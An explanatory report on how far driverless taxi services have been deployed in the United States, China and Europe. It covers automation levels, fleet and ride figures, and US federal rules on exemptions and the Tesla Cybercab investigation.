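# Self-driving car deployment in the United States, China and Europe: why it is uneven and why the forecasts were missed

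## What counts as a deployed self-driving car

A self-driving car is a car in which a computer does driving that a person would otherwise do. The term covers products as different as private cars that steer themselves along a motorway while the owner watches and robotaxis, which carry passengers for hire under the control of an automated driving system. A robotaxi may have a safety driver on board, a trained employee who watches the system and can take over. It is driverless only when nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. Driverless robotaxis carry paying passengers every day in several American and Chinese cities, while most European services in 2026 are pilots or keep a person at the wheel.

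Everyday vocabulary hides these differences. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard engineering reference, lists "self-driving" among the terms to avoid. People use it to mean that no driver is present, that nobody is doing the driving, or that a machine is doing any part of the driving. Product names add to the confusion. Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that the company renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading.

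### The levels of driving automation

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, by how three tasks are divided between the human and the system: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, and dealing with the situation when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. SAE calls the third task the fallback. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed; adaptive cruise control, for example, controls speed. Levels 2 to 4 are the ones that matter commercially. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a competent person could, and no car in service does that.

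| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human, at all times | Human, immediately | Hands-free motorway driving in a new Mercedes |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Mercedes Drive Pilot, at up to 95 km/h |
| 4 | System | System | System | A robotaxi inside its own part of a city |

*Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a Level 2 feature that works at up to 130 km/h, can start overtaking by itself, and reaches German buyers at the end of 2026. Mercedes requires the driver to be ready to take over at every moment. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE document, gives a good rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

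At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must stay awake and respond when the system asks. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. European carmakers are retreating from Level 3. Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, from the new S-Class, according to Matta's *BYD gegen Mercedes*. BMW plans to stop offering its Level 3 system in the 7 Series and Stellantis has shelved its own, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The analysts it cites blame narrow operating conditions, high cost and infrequent use. Carmakers also take on part of the responsibility while the system drives, which brings more testing and legal risk. In China, the carmaker BYD announced a licence on 2 December 2026 to test Level 3 at 120 km/h. The licence covers only BYD's own test cars, and a BYD manager has suggested that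 customers could get the system in 2028.

A Level 4 system handles the fallback itself, so it can operate without a human. It is not necessarily more capable than a Level 3 system. SAE points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and that a Level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and no test is required to establish it. A Level 4 prototype is therefore still Level 4 with a safety driver in it, and a company's announced "Level 4 robotaxi" may or may not have someone at the wheel.

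### Why millions of Level 2 cars are not driverless cars

Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving for the third quarter of 2026. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that the figure includes owners who paid once, some of them years ago. The fleet is very large by industry standards, and all of it is Level 2. According to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), some owners use the system for 95% of their trips, but the person at the wheel is still responsible throughout.

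The distinction between supervised and driverless cars matters even when the software does nearly all the driving, because the human is the fallback for every mile, including the miles on which nothing happens. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles. With an attentive owner behind the wheel, it may be a useful assistant. In a driverless fleet covering four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's robotaxis drove each week in early 2026, the same system would make 4,000 serious mistakes a week with nobody there to correct them. Removing the human requires a far lower error rate and a way for the car to cope after an error.

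Tesla makes the same distinction in its own plans. The company now aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only in its robotaxi zones, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026).

### How a robotaxi service works

A passenger orders the car through an app and sets the destination. The automated driving system does the rest. It detects and classifies what is around the car, plans the next manoeuvre, steers, brakes and signals. The Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV that Uber has chosen for its San Francisco Bay Area service, carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These feed software from Nuro, which runs on an Nvidia computer, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* (2026). Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary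 that leads the American market, and Amazon's Zoox also use all three kinds of sensor. Tesla uses only cameras (Condon, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service*, 2026).

Makers design every such system for particular places, roads, speeds, times of day and weather. The industry calls these limits the system's "operational design domain". The area on a customer's map can be smaller, because a regulator may permit less than the system can handle and a company may choose to serve less than the regulator permits. In May 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Nuro a permit for driverless testing in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 mph, day or night, Electrek reported. When the tests began in November, they covered four towns. SAE notes that a manufacturer may also consider revenue and risk when setting the limits, so a small service area is weak evidence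 of what the technology can do.

When a self-driving car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it asks for remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise the car, usually without steering it. SAE gives two examples. In one, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced road works. In the other, the car has stopped for a large object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In both cases the car still does the driving. Waymo (2024) compared its version to phoning a friend. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) added that the system can reject the advice and that remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor the cars. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

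That ratio rules out the suspicion that people are secretly steering the whole fleet, but it does not show what an agent does while helping a particular car. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety specialist Phil Koopman argues that being "in charge" of the driving is not the same as performing all of it, so a person who gives "guidance" may be doing some of the driving. That would raise questions about the person's licence, location and accountability. Practice also varies between companies. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese operators Baidu and WeRide use remote staff who can drive the vehicles, and that Tesla's staff in Austin can intervene when a car gets stuck, though it calls the details opaque. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey opened an investigation in February 2026 and wrote to seven American companies about their use of remote staff.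 The role of these staff also affects how a system is classified, because under SAE's definitions a system that relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, regardless of its maker's label.

When a part fails or the car cannot continue, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing the car to a stable stop at the roadside if it can and in its own lane if it can't. In some cases the car may return to base. A stop that protects the passenger can still leave the car in other people's way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to move a Waymo at the scene of a shooting. The officer needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute more, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. For ordinary breakdowns, Waymo promises customers that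 a roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination.

A driverless service still employs many people and needs depots, where staff charge, clean and repair the cars and check that they are fit to go out. A depot has to be close to customers because the cars earn no fares on the drive there and back.

### From first test to open service

A company usually goes through five steps. It tests with a safety driver, tests without one, gives free rides to invited passengers (often its own employees), starts charging fares, and then opens the service to anyone. The order varies, and some companies carry passengers long before they remove the safety driver.

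Uber's Bay Area project with Nuro and Lucid will take more than a year to go from supervised testing to paid rides, even if it keeps to its current schedule. In October 2025 people were still driving the test cars manually, and Uber planned to offer driverless rides the next year, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Supervised testing of the automated system began that December. From April 2026 Uber employees could order a ride with a safety driver at the wheel, partly to test pick-ups and drop-offs, which are among the hardest parts of a robotaxi trip. Driverless tests began on 24 November, according to Moon (2026) in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Employees are to ride in the driverless cars next, and the companies plan to open to paying passengers in the first quarter of 2027, according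 to Faisal (2026) in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*. In January 2026 the companies had expected to start commercial service that year, PhocusWire (2026) reported.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with safety drivers aboard, and later ran cars without them. On 3 September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026) quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the service was open to the whole public by then.

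Companies and journalists may call any of these steps a "launch". In the Bay Area project, the word refers to the start of commercial rides, due in 2027. In Austin, headlines used it for a new vehicle, although Tesla had already been carrying passengers there for 15 months. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, used it for driverless rides that Hyundai's subsidiary Motional now offers to Uber customers. Two cities that have both "launched" can therefore be years apart. In one, employees may be riding beside a safety driver, while in the other anyone with a phone can hail a car with nobody at the wheel.

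Under a stricter, more useful test, a driverless taxi service is fully deployed in a city when any member of the public can pay for a ride, without an invitation, in a car with nobody on board responsible for driving. If a service falls short of this, any account of its deployment should state which step it reached and when.

### What a service needs in a given place

To pass that test, an operator needs five things in the same place at the same time:

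1. A system that can drive there, on the local roads, in the local weather and among the local drivers.
2. A vehicle that is legal to build. This is easier for a converted SUV than for a Cybercab, because many vehicle rules assume a steering wheel and pedals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need an exemption to depart from a standard, whereas European ones need an authority's approval before they sell.
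3. Permission to run the vehicle driverless on public roads.
4. A licence to charge fares, which may come from a different authority.
5. Money to run at a loss until the service pays.

The legal permissions are easy to confuse. In California, the DMV permits testing on the road, while the Public Utilities Commission oversees the carrying of passengers. S&P Global's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* reports that Nuro needed the commission's separate "Drivered Pilot" permit for its robotaxi programme. With both approvals, Nuro could carry passengers with a safety driver and could run cars empty. It could not yet carry passengers without a driver, and it could not charge any passengers, according to EVMagz.

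Governments can also withhold any of the three legal items from a foreign company while granting them to a domestic one, so the same car may qualify in one market and not in another. The Bay Area project gives a sense of how much money is involved. Nuro had 100 Lucid SUVs in its engineering fleet when employee rides began, and Uber plans to deploy at least 35,000.

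## Where driverless cars carry passengers, and since when

At the end of 2026, Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the world. Three Chinese companies, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, together appear to have more robotaxis than Waymo, but China has four times as many people as the United States. Europe has a few small services, including one in Zagreb that has carried invited passengers without a safety driver since September.

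The table covers only robotaxis and, where the figures allow, separates each Chinese company's fleet in China from its fleet abroad. A dash means that a figure is missing or not comparable.

| Operator | Places | Fleet | Rides | Driverless? | Open to anyone? | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 14 US cities | At least 3,800 | 357,000 a week in California; roughly 540,000 nationally (estimate) | Yes | In most cities | Sept–Oct 2026 |
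| Tesla | Austin, Houston | — | — | In Austin, yes | In Austin, yes | Sept–Oct 2026 |
| Zoox | Las Vegas, San Francisco | — | — | Yes | Las Vegas yes, San Francisco by waiting list | Nov 2025 |
| Apollo Go, all countries | 30 cities, including test sites | Over 1,000 (May 2025) | About 250,000 a week (Oct 2025) | In several cities | In several cities | Cities: Oct 2026 |
| Apollo Go, abroad | Dubai; tests in London | — | — | In Dubai, yes | — | Sept 2026 |
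| Pony.ai, China | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Beijing, Shanghai | Most of 2,768 | — | Yes | Yes | 30 Sept 2026 |
| Pony.ai, Zagreb | Zagreb | About 10 (estimate) | Several thousand since April | Invited passengers only | Yes, with a safety driver | 31 Oct 2026 |
| WeRide, China | Mainly Guangzhou | About 1,700 (by subtraction) | 21 per car per day | In part | Yes | 31 Oct 2026 |
| WeRide, Gulf | Abu Dhabi, Dubai | About 600 | — | In part | Yes | 31 Oct 2026 |
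| WeRide, Switzerland | Canton of Zurich | — | Over 20,000 in total | — | — | 30 Sept 2026 |
| Uber and Wayve | London | Small | — | No | Yes | 3 Sept 2026 |

### The American services

Three regions held about two-thirds of Waymo's cars on 1 September. In Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each. Sources differ on the number of cities Waymo serves. Herger gives 13 metropolitan areas, or 15 cities with San José counted separately, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gives 14.

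Compton's count includes places where the service was not yet open to the general public. In early September, Waymo was gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. It dropped that restriction in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), but the announcement did not include Denver.

The service areas in Bloomberg's breakdown total roughly 1,590 square miles. In late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 more in five regions, an area about the size of Tesla's entire Houston zone, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Area is a poor guide to fleet size, since Waymo's Phoenix zone is slightly larger than its Bay Area zone but has fewer than half as many cars.

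The best ride count comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, which publishes data that operators must file. Hubbard (2026) analyzes the third-quarter data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, its highest monthly total there. It averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, while recovering from a suspension of freeway driving. September's weekly rate was only about 8% above the April peak, so growth in Waymo's biggest market has slowed since the spring.

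Waymo gave about 536,000 rides a week nationwide in September, if its cars outside California complete as many rides per mile as those in the state. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at 50 million miles a quarter, and the California data show 33.3 million of those miles in California. The estimate scales up California's 357,000 weekly rides in September by the ratio of those mileages (357,000 × 50 ÷ 33.3). It fits the usual description of Waymo as giving more than half a million rides a week.

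Herger's estimate is much higher, around 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week. It starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area and scales up by that region's share of the fleet. But 1.4 million is also Waymo's monthly average for all of California in the second quarter, so Herger probably used a statewide figure as a regional one. Scaling by California's share of the fleet, at least 2,100 of the 3,800 cars, gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or 580,000 a week, which is close to the estimate from mileage.

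Tesla and Zoox are harder to classify. Tesla's Austin service is open to the public, but the size of its zones is a poor guide to how many cars operate in them at once. Zoox opened free driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began admitting people from a waiting list in San Francisco that November. Because the rides were free, neither service met the full test of deployment at the time. Motional also began driverless operations in Las Vegas in December 2026.

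### The Chinese fleets at home and abroad

Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its results announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The company does not say how many of the cars are in China, but the great majority probably are, because the only foreign passenger service it describes is the small one in Zagreb.

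Pony.ai's largest service is in Guangzhou, where the company has joined two zones into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres (about 390 square miles), larger than any single Waymo zone in Bloomberg's breakdown. In Shenzhen its driverless cars serve the international airport, and in Shanghai it is adding newly licensed driverless cars in the Pudong district. The company also lists Hangzhou, Chongqing and the Hengqin district of Zhuhai, but 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿元，同比增长75.2%*, describes the work there as deployment and testing, so the full list overstates where people can hail a car.

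WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports a Level 4 fleet of about 4,100 vehicles on 31 October, including more than 2,300 robotaxis. About 600 of the robotaxis were in the Middle East, up from 400 three months earlier. That leaves about 1,700 for China and the company's small services elsewhere. The older figure of 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July is consistent with the company's reported growth of 26% over the following quarter.

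The quarter of WeRide's fleet that operates abroad brings in more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue. In China, the company reports an average of 21 rides per car per day, which 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) gives as the figure for Guangzhou. Waymo's cars in California averaged roughly 24 rides a day each in September, based on the fleet size at the start of that month, so working robotaxis seem to be about equally busy in the two countries.

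Apollo Go is the least transparent of the three. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that it had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, a little over two-fifths of Waymo's quarterly mileage. The 30 cities include London, where Apollo Go is testing on open roads with Uber and Lyft, and Hong Kong, where it is testing driverless cars on the airport island. In Dubai it runs a driverless commercial service and doubled its fleet during the quarter. The last widely reported ride count is from November 2025, when Baidu said Apollo Go had averaged more than 250,000 driverless rides a week that October.

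City counts grow further when they include vehicles other than robotaxis. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026) puts WeRide in more than 60 cities in 13 countries. 凤凰网 lists four places outside China where the company offers robotaxi rides: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore and the canton of Zurich. The rest of the foreign total comes from its other activities, including self-driving buses and street sweepers.

### The European services

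London's first robotaxi service opened on 3 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), Uber and the British company Wayve began with a small number of converted Ford Mustang Mach-Es, each with a person behind the wheel. The companies need further approval to remove that person, and Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, could not say how long approval would take.

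Zagreb is further along, although the service is tiny. On 8 April 2026, Pony.ai and its partners began carrying paying passengers, who book through Uber or the app of Verne, a Croatian company. In September they started driverless rides for invited passengers, which Pony.ai describes as the first in Europe. By the end of October the cars had completed several thousand trips and covered a little over 200,000 kilometres, an average of less than 1,000 kilometres a day. If "several thousand" means 5,000, the service carried about 24 parties a day, compared with 51,000 a day for Waymo in California in September.

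WeRide's service with the Swiss railways in the canton of Zurich had carried passengers on over 20,000 trips by the end of September. WeRide says its bus at Zurich Airport now runs without safety staff, but it doesn't say this about the service's robotaxis.

The other European cities are at earlier stages:

- **Madrid:** WeRide and Uber plan to open by the end of 2026, according to Monika (2026), in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*. WeRide calls the permit it received in September an operating licence, but what the permit allows is putting the cars on public roads for testing, and mapping of the city has only just begun.
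- **Munich:** Waymo plans driverless rides from 2027 and is sending cars with drivers to map the city first. The headline of Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) overlooks Zagreb, which is also in the EU and had been selling supervised rides for more than four months.
- **Manchester:** Pony.ai has begun road tests.
- **Oslo:** The public transport authority, Ruter, chose self-driving vans from Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia in 2025 for a trial that starts with safety drivers.

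Far more driverless cars are planned for Europe than are on its roads. 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026) reports that Uber and other partners have committed to deploying more than 4,000 Pony.ai cars, over 2,000 of them in five European cities. But in its own stock exchange announcement, Pony.ai describes the 4,000 as still under negotiation. The announcement is the better guide because companies have reason to word such documents carefully.

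### When each region reached each step

The next table gives the first date for each step and the gaps in years. For steps Europe has not reached, the gap runs to early December 2026 and is still growing.

| Step | United States | China | Europe | US to China | China to Europe | US to Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passenger in a driverless car on public roads | Oct 2015, Austin (Google) | Jan 2021, Shenzhen (AutoX) | Sept 2026, Zagreb (Pony.ai) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
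| First paid driverless ride | Oct 2020, Phoenix (Waymo) | Aug 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing (Baidu) | Not yet | 1.8 | 4.3+ | 6.2+ |
| First driverless service open to anyone | Oct 2020, Phoenix (Waymo) | Aug 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing (Baidu) | Not yet | 1.8 | 4.3+ | 6.2+ |
| First thousand robotaxis | By May 2025 (Waymo) | By May 2025 (Baidu) | Not yet | About 0 | 1.6+ | 1.6+ |

The first row overstates the US lead because the 2015 ride was a single demonstration, in which Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in a Google prototype. Google's car project became Waymo, which began regularly running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb in October 2017. Counting from then, China was a little over three years behind. The European date is for cars only; driverless minibuses had already run on short fixed routes.

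The Chinese dates for paid and open service also need some care, because Baidu's first permits covered a handful of cars in limited districts during the day. They count because the cars were driverless and the public could pay to ride in them, but the scale was closer to a pilot program.

China introduced robotaxi services with safety drivers almost as early as the United States. Pony.ai launched its PonyPilot service in Guangzhou in 2018, according to 虎嗅网, the same year Waymo began charging for supervised rides in Phoenix. The United States took the lead by removing the driver earlier, but it had lost that lead by the time fleets passed a thousand cars. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025, the month Baidu announced that it had more than 1,000.

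Large fleets are recent in both China and the United States. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue fell from $9.0 million in 2022 to $7.3 million in 2024, but reached $17.8 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a figure that includes sales of cars to partners as well as fares. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February 2026 to at least 3,800 in September. In August, Waymo opened its new Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

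### Robotaxis per million residents

Dividing fleet sizes by population makes the comparison fairer, because raw totals favour large countries. The United States has about 342 million people and China about 1,405 million. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland together have about 535 million.

- **United States:** 3,800 ÷ 342 = 11.1 robotaxis per million residents. This counts only Waymo, so the true figure is higher.
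- **China:** (2,768 + 1,700 + 1,000) ÷ 1,405 = 3.9 per million. The sum treats all of Pony.ai's cars as Chinese and uses Apollo Go's old total of 1,000.
- **Europe:** 100 ÷ 535 = 0.2 per million. The 100 is a generous guess for all the services that carry passengers.

The least certain figure here is the size of Apollo Go's fleet, which has probably grown since May 2025. The fleet would need more than 11,000 cars for China to match the American rate. It would then be almost three times as large as Waymo's while driving less than half as far. The order of the three regions therefore holds, even though the Chinese figure is rough.

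National averages also do not show how local these services are. Most Americans live nowhere near a robotaxi, while the Bay Area, with about 7.7 million people, has more than 1,200 Waymo cars. That is about 155 per million people, 14 times the American average.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

Apollo Go is in the most cities if test sites are counted. Waymo has the largest known fleet of any company. Based on the figures above, however, China has more robotaxis in total than the United States, unless Tesla's fleet is much larger than its limited service suggests.

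The number of rides is less certain. If every Pony.ai and WeRide car in China completed 21 rides a day, WeRide's average, the two companies would provide about 650,000 rides a week. Adding Apollo Go's October 2025 figure of 250,000 brings the total to about 900,000, compared with about 540,000 for Waymo. But this estimate assumes every car is in service every day, including new cars still awaiting permits, so the real total could be much lower. China may provide more rides than the United States, but even the high estimate gives it fewer than half as many per resident.

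These figures also differ in quality. California's ride counts come from mandatory regulatory filings that use a fixed definition. The Pony.ai and WeRide fleet figures come from stock exchange announcements. Companies can face legal penalties if these announcements mislead investors, but the figures are unaudited and each company decides which vehicles to count. Waymo's fleet size in each city, the number of cities given for Apollo Go and all European trip totals are company claims.

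Nobody publishes a good count of the people who live inside robotaxi service areas. Waymo's zones covered about 1,840 square miles after the October expansion. If they average 4,000 to 6,000 residents per square mile, a plausible range for such American cities, 7 to 11 million people live in them, or 2–3% of the US population. To match that share, China's services would have to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the combined population of Guangzhou and Wuhan. China may well have more people living in service areas than the United States, but they are probably a smaller share of its population.

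Maps of permits make deployment look much wider than maps of service do. Waymo's latest filing in California lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five, because the state approved a large expansion in August. Hubbard points out that the state redacts the number of trips in each tract, so the list shows where Waymo may operate, not where it has carried passengers.

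## How the United States permits driverless cars

No single authority in the United States decides whether a driverless taxi service may open. The federal government regulates the vehicle, including its brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. The states regulate driving through traffic law, licences, registration and insurance. Depending on the place, a state agency or a city grants permission to carry paying passengers. An automated driving system does not fit neatly into the division between federal and state regulation because it is both part of the vehicle and the driver.

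Federal law bars a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. No federal standard covers how well a computer drives, so each state has been free to write its own rules or none.

### Why a converted car needs no federal approval

The United States uses a system of self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets the safety standards, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet them, and the agency checks afterwards. A new model can go on sale without NHTSA's prior approval.

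Waymo built its fleet on this rule. It bought electric SUVs that Jaguar had already certified, with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Waymo adds sensors and a computer but leaves the required equipment in place, so the car still meets every standard. The standards require a brake pedal but not a human driver, so Waymo could remove its safety drivers without asking federal officials. Zoox, whose vehicle has no pedals, needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not, as TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes.

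NHTSA's influence over a converted car begins once the car is on the road. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. It can also investigate a suspected defect and force a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means new software. In July 2026, after NHTSA had warned the industry about cars getting in the way of emergency crews, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026).

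### The exemption process

A manufacturer may not sell or deploy a vehicle that fails a federal standard unless it has an exemption. U.S. Code's *Title 49* sets out how to get one. The manufacturer applies, and must show that the exemption would serve the public interest and fit the aims of the safety law. It must also prove one of four things:

- Meeting the standard would cause it substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply.
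- The exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires.
- The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- The standard would stop it from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as one that complies.

The last of these suits makers of driverless cars best, and it requires a detailed safety analysis. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments and gives its reasons if it grants the request. Each exempt car must carry a permanent label naming the standards it does not meet.

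The hardship route is open only to companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year, and its exemptions last up to three years. The other three routes allow at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period, for up to two years. A company can apply for a renewal.

The cap of 2,500 cars a year allows 5,000 over two years, more than Waymo's whole fleet in September 2026, so it would limit only a company planning a much larger fleet. Uber's planned 35,000 Lucid SUVs would take 14 years to deploy under the cap, but it does not apply to them because they have steering wheels. The law therefore gives companies a strong reason to keep manual controls even though nobody will use them.

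Seeking an exemption also takes time. InsideEVs reports that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, requested one for a shuttle called the Origin and never received it.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox makes a vehicle with two rows of seats that face each other. In 2022 it tried to avoid the exemption process by self-certifying the vehicle, and NHTSA investigated. They resolved the dispute in August 2025, when the agency allowed Zoox to give demonstration rides. Gullapalli (2025) explains in *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox's self-driving vehicles* that this was the first such permission for an American-built vehicle, because the demonstration programme had previously covered only imports. NHTSA exempted 347 imported self-driving vehicles between 2016 and 2024, according to a footnote in its letter to Zoox.

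Zoox needed a commercial exemption to charge fares. It applied on 22 August 2025 to be exempted from parts of eight standards, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The standards cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glass and crash protection. NHTSA asked for more information, opened the application to comment in March 2026 and granted it on 30 July, 11 months after Zoox applied. The exemption runs to 31 July 2028.

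NHTSA's comparison was narrower than the phrase "overall safety" suggests. For instance, the agency asked whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. In its decision, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), it said that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption.

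NHTSA can attach terms to its permission, and it set many for Zoox. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists many of them. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. The cars may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Zoox must report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and must be able to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. Carrier Management adds that the remote staff must be in the United States, that Zoox must publish maps of where it operates and that it may not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can tighten or loosen these terms as the technology changes, and can withdraw its permission.

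Federal regulators therefore supervise a Zoox much more closely than a Waymo, although both carry passengers with nobody driving. The legal difference exists because the Zoox has no manual controls, and whether a car has them is little indication of how well it drives itself.

After this approval, Zoox still had to meet Nevada's and California's requirements before it could charge for rides, Smart Cities Dive reported.

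### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA would rather change the standards than keep granting exceptions to them. On 24 June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will drive. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, names Tesla and Zoox as the main beneficiaries. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances, but testers would trigger the brakes another way. A car that keeps its manual controls would have to meet all the existing rules, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

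The steering wheel is a smaller regulatory obstacle than is often assumed. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg that federal standards do not require one and only refer to it indirectly (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

By the end of July NHTSA had proposed or announced changes to all of the eight standards in the Zoox case except the one on glass. The agency said in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that it expects individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the work is complete. In September it hoped to finish "in the coming months" and stressed that the old standards applied until then.

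These changes remove requirements for hardware. Writing a standard for driving itself is much harder, because the law requires an objective test, and manufacturers must be able to know in advance whether they will pass it. NHTSA is providing $5 million over three years for a group of experts to help develop one. Morrison wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which looks optimistic because the group's three years end about six months later.

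### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without waiting for the new rules. It told NHTSA at the time that it had certified the car as meeting all applicable standards, and the agency opened an investigation the same day. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles.

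A week later NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The existing brake standard requires a foot control, which the Cybercab lacks. NHTSA also asked about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them afterwards might break the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment.

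Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers are not "applicable" to a car that has none. If that argument succeeds, Tesla will not need an exemption and will avoid the limit on numbers, expiry date and special terms that come with one. That matters a great deal because Tesla wants to build Cybercabs by the millions, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains. It matters less today, since the 1,000 cars under investigation would fit well within a single exemption.

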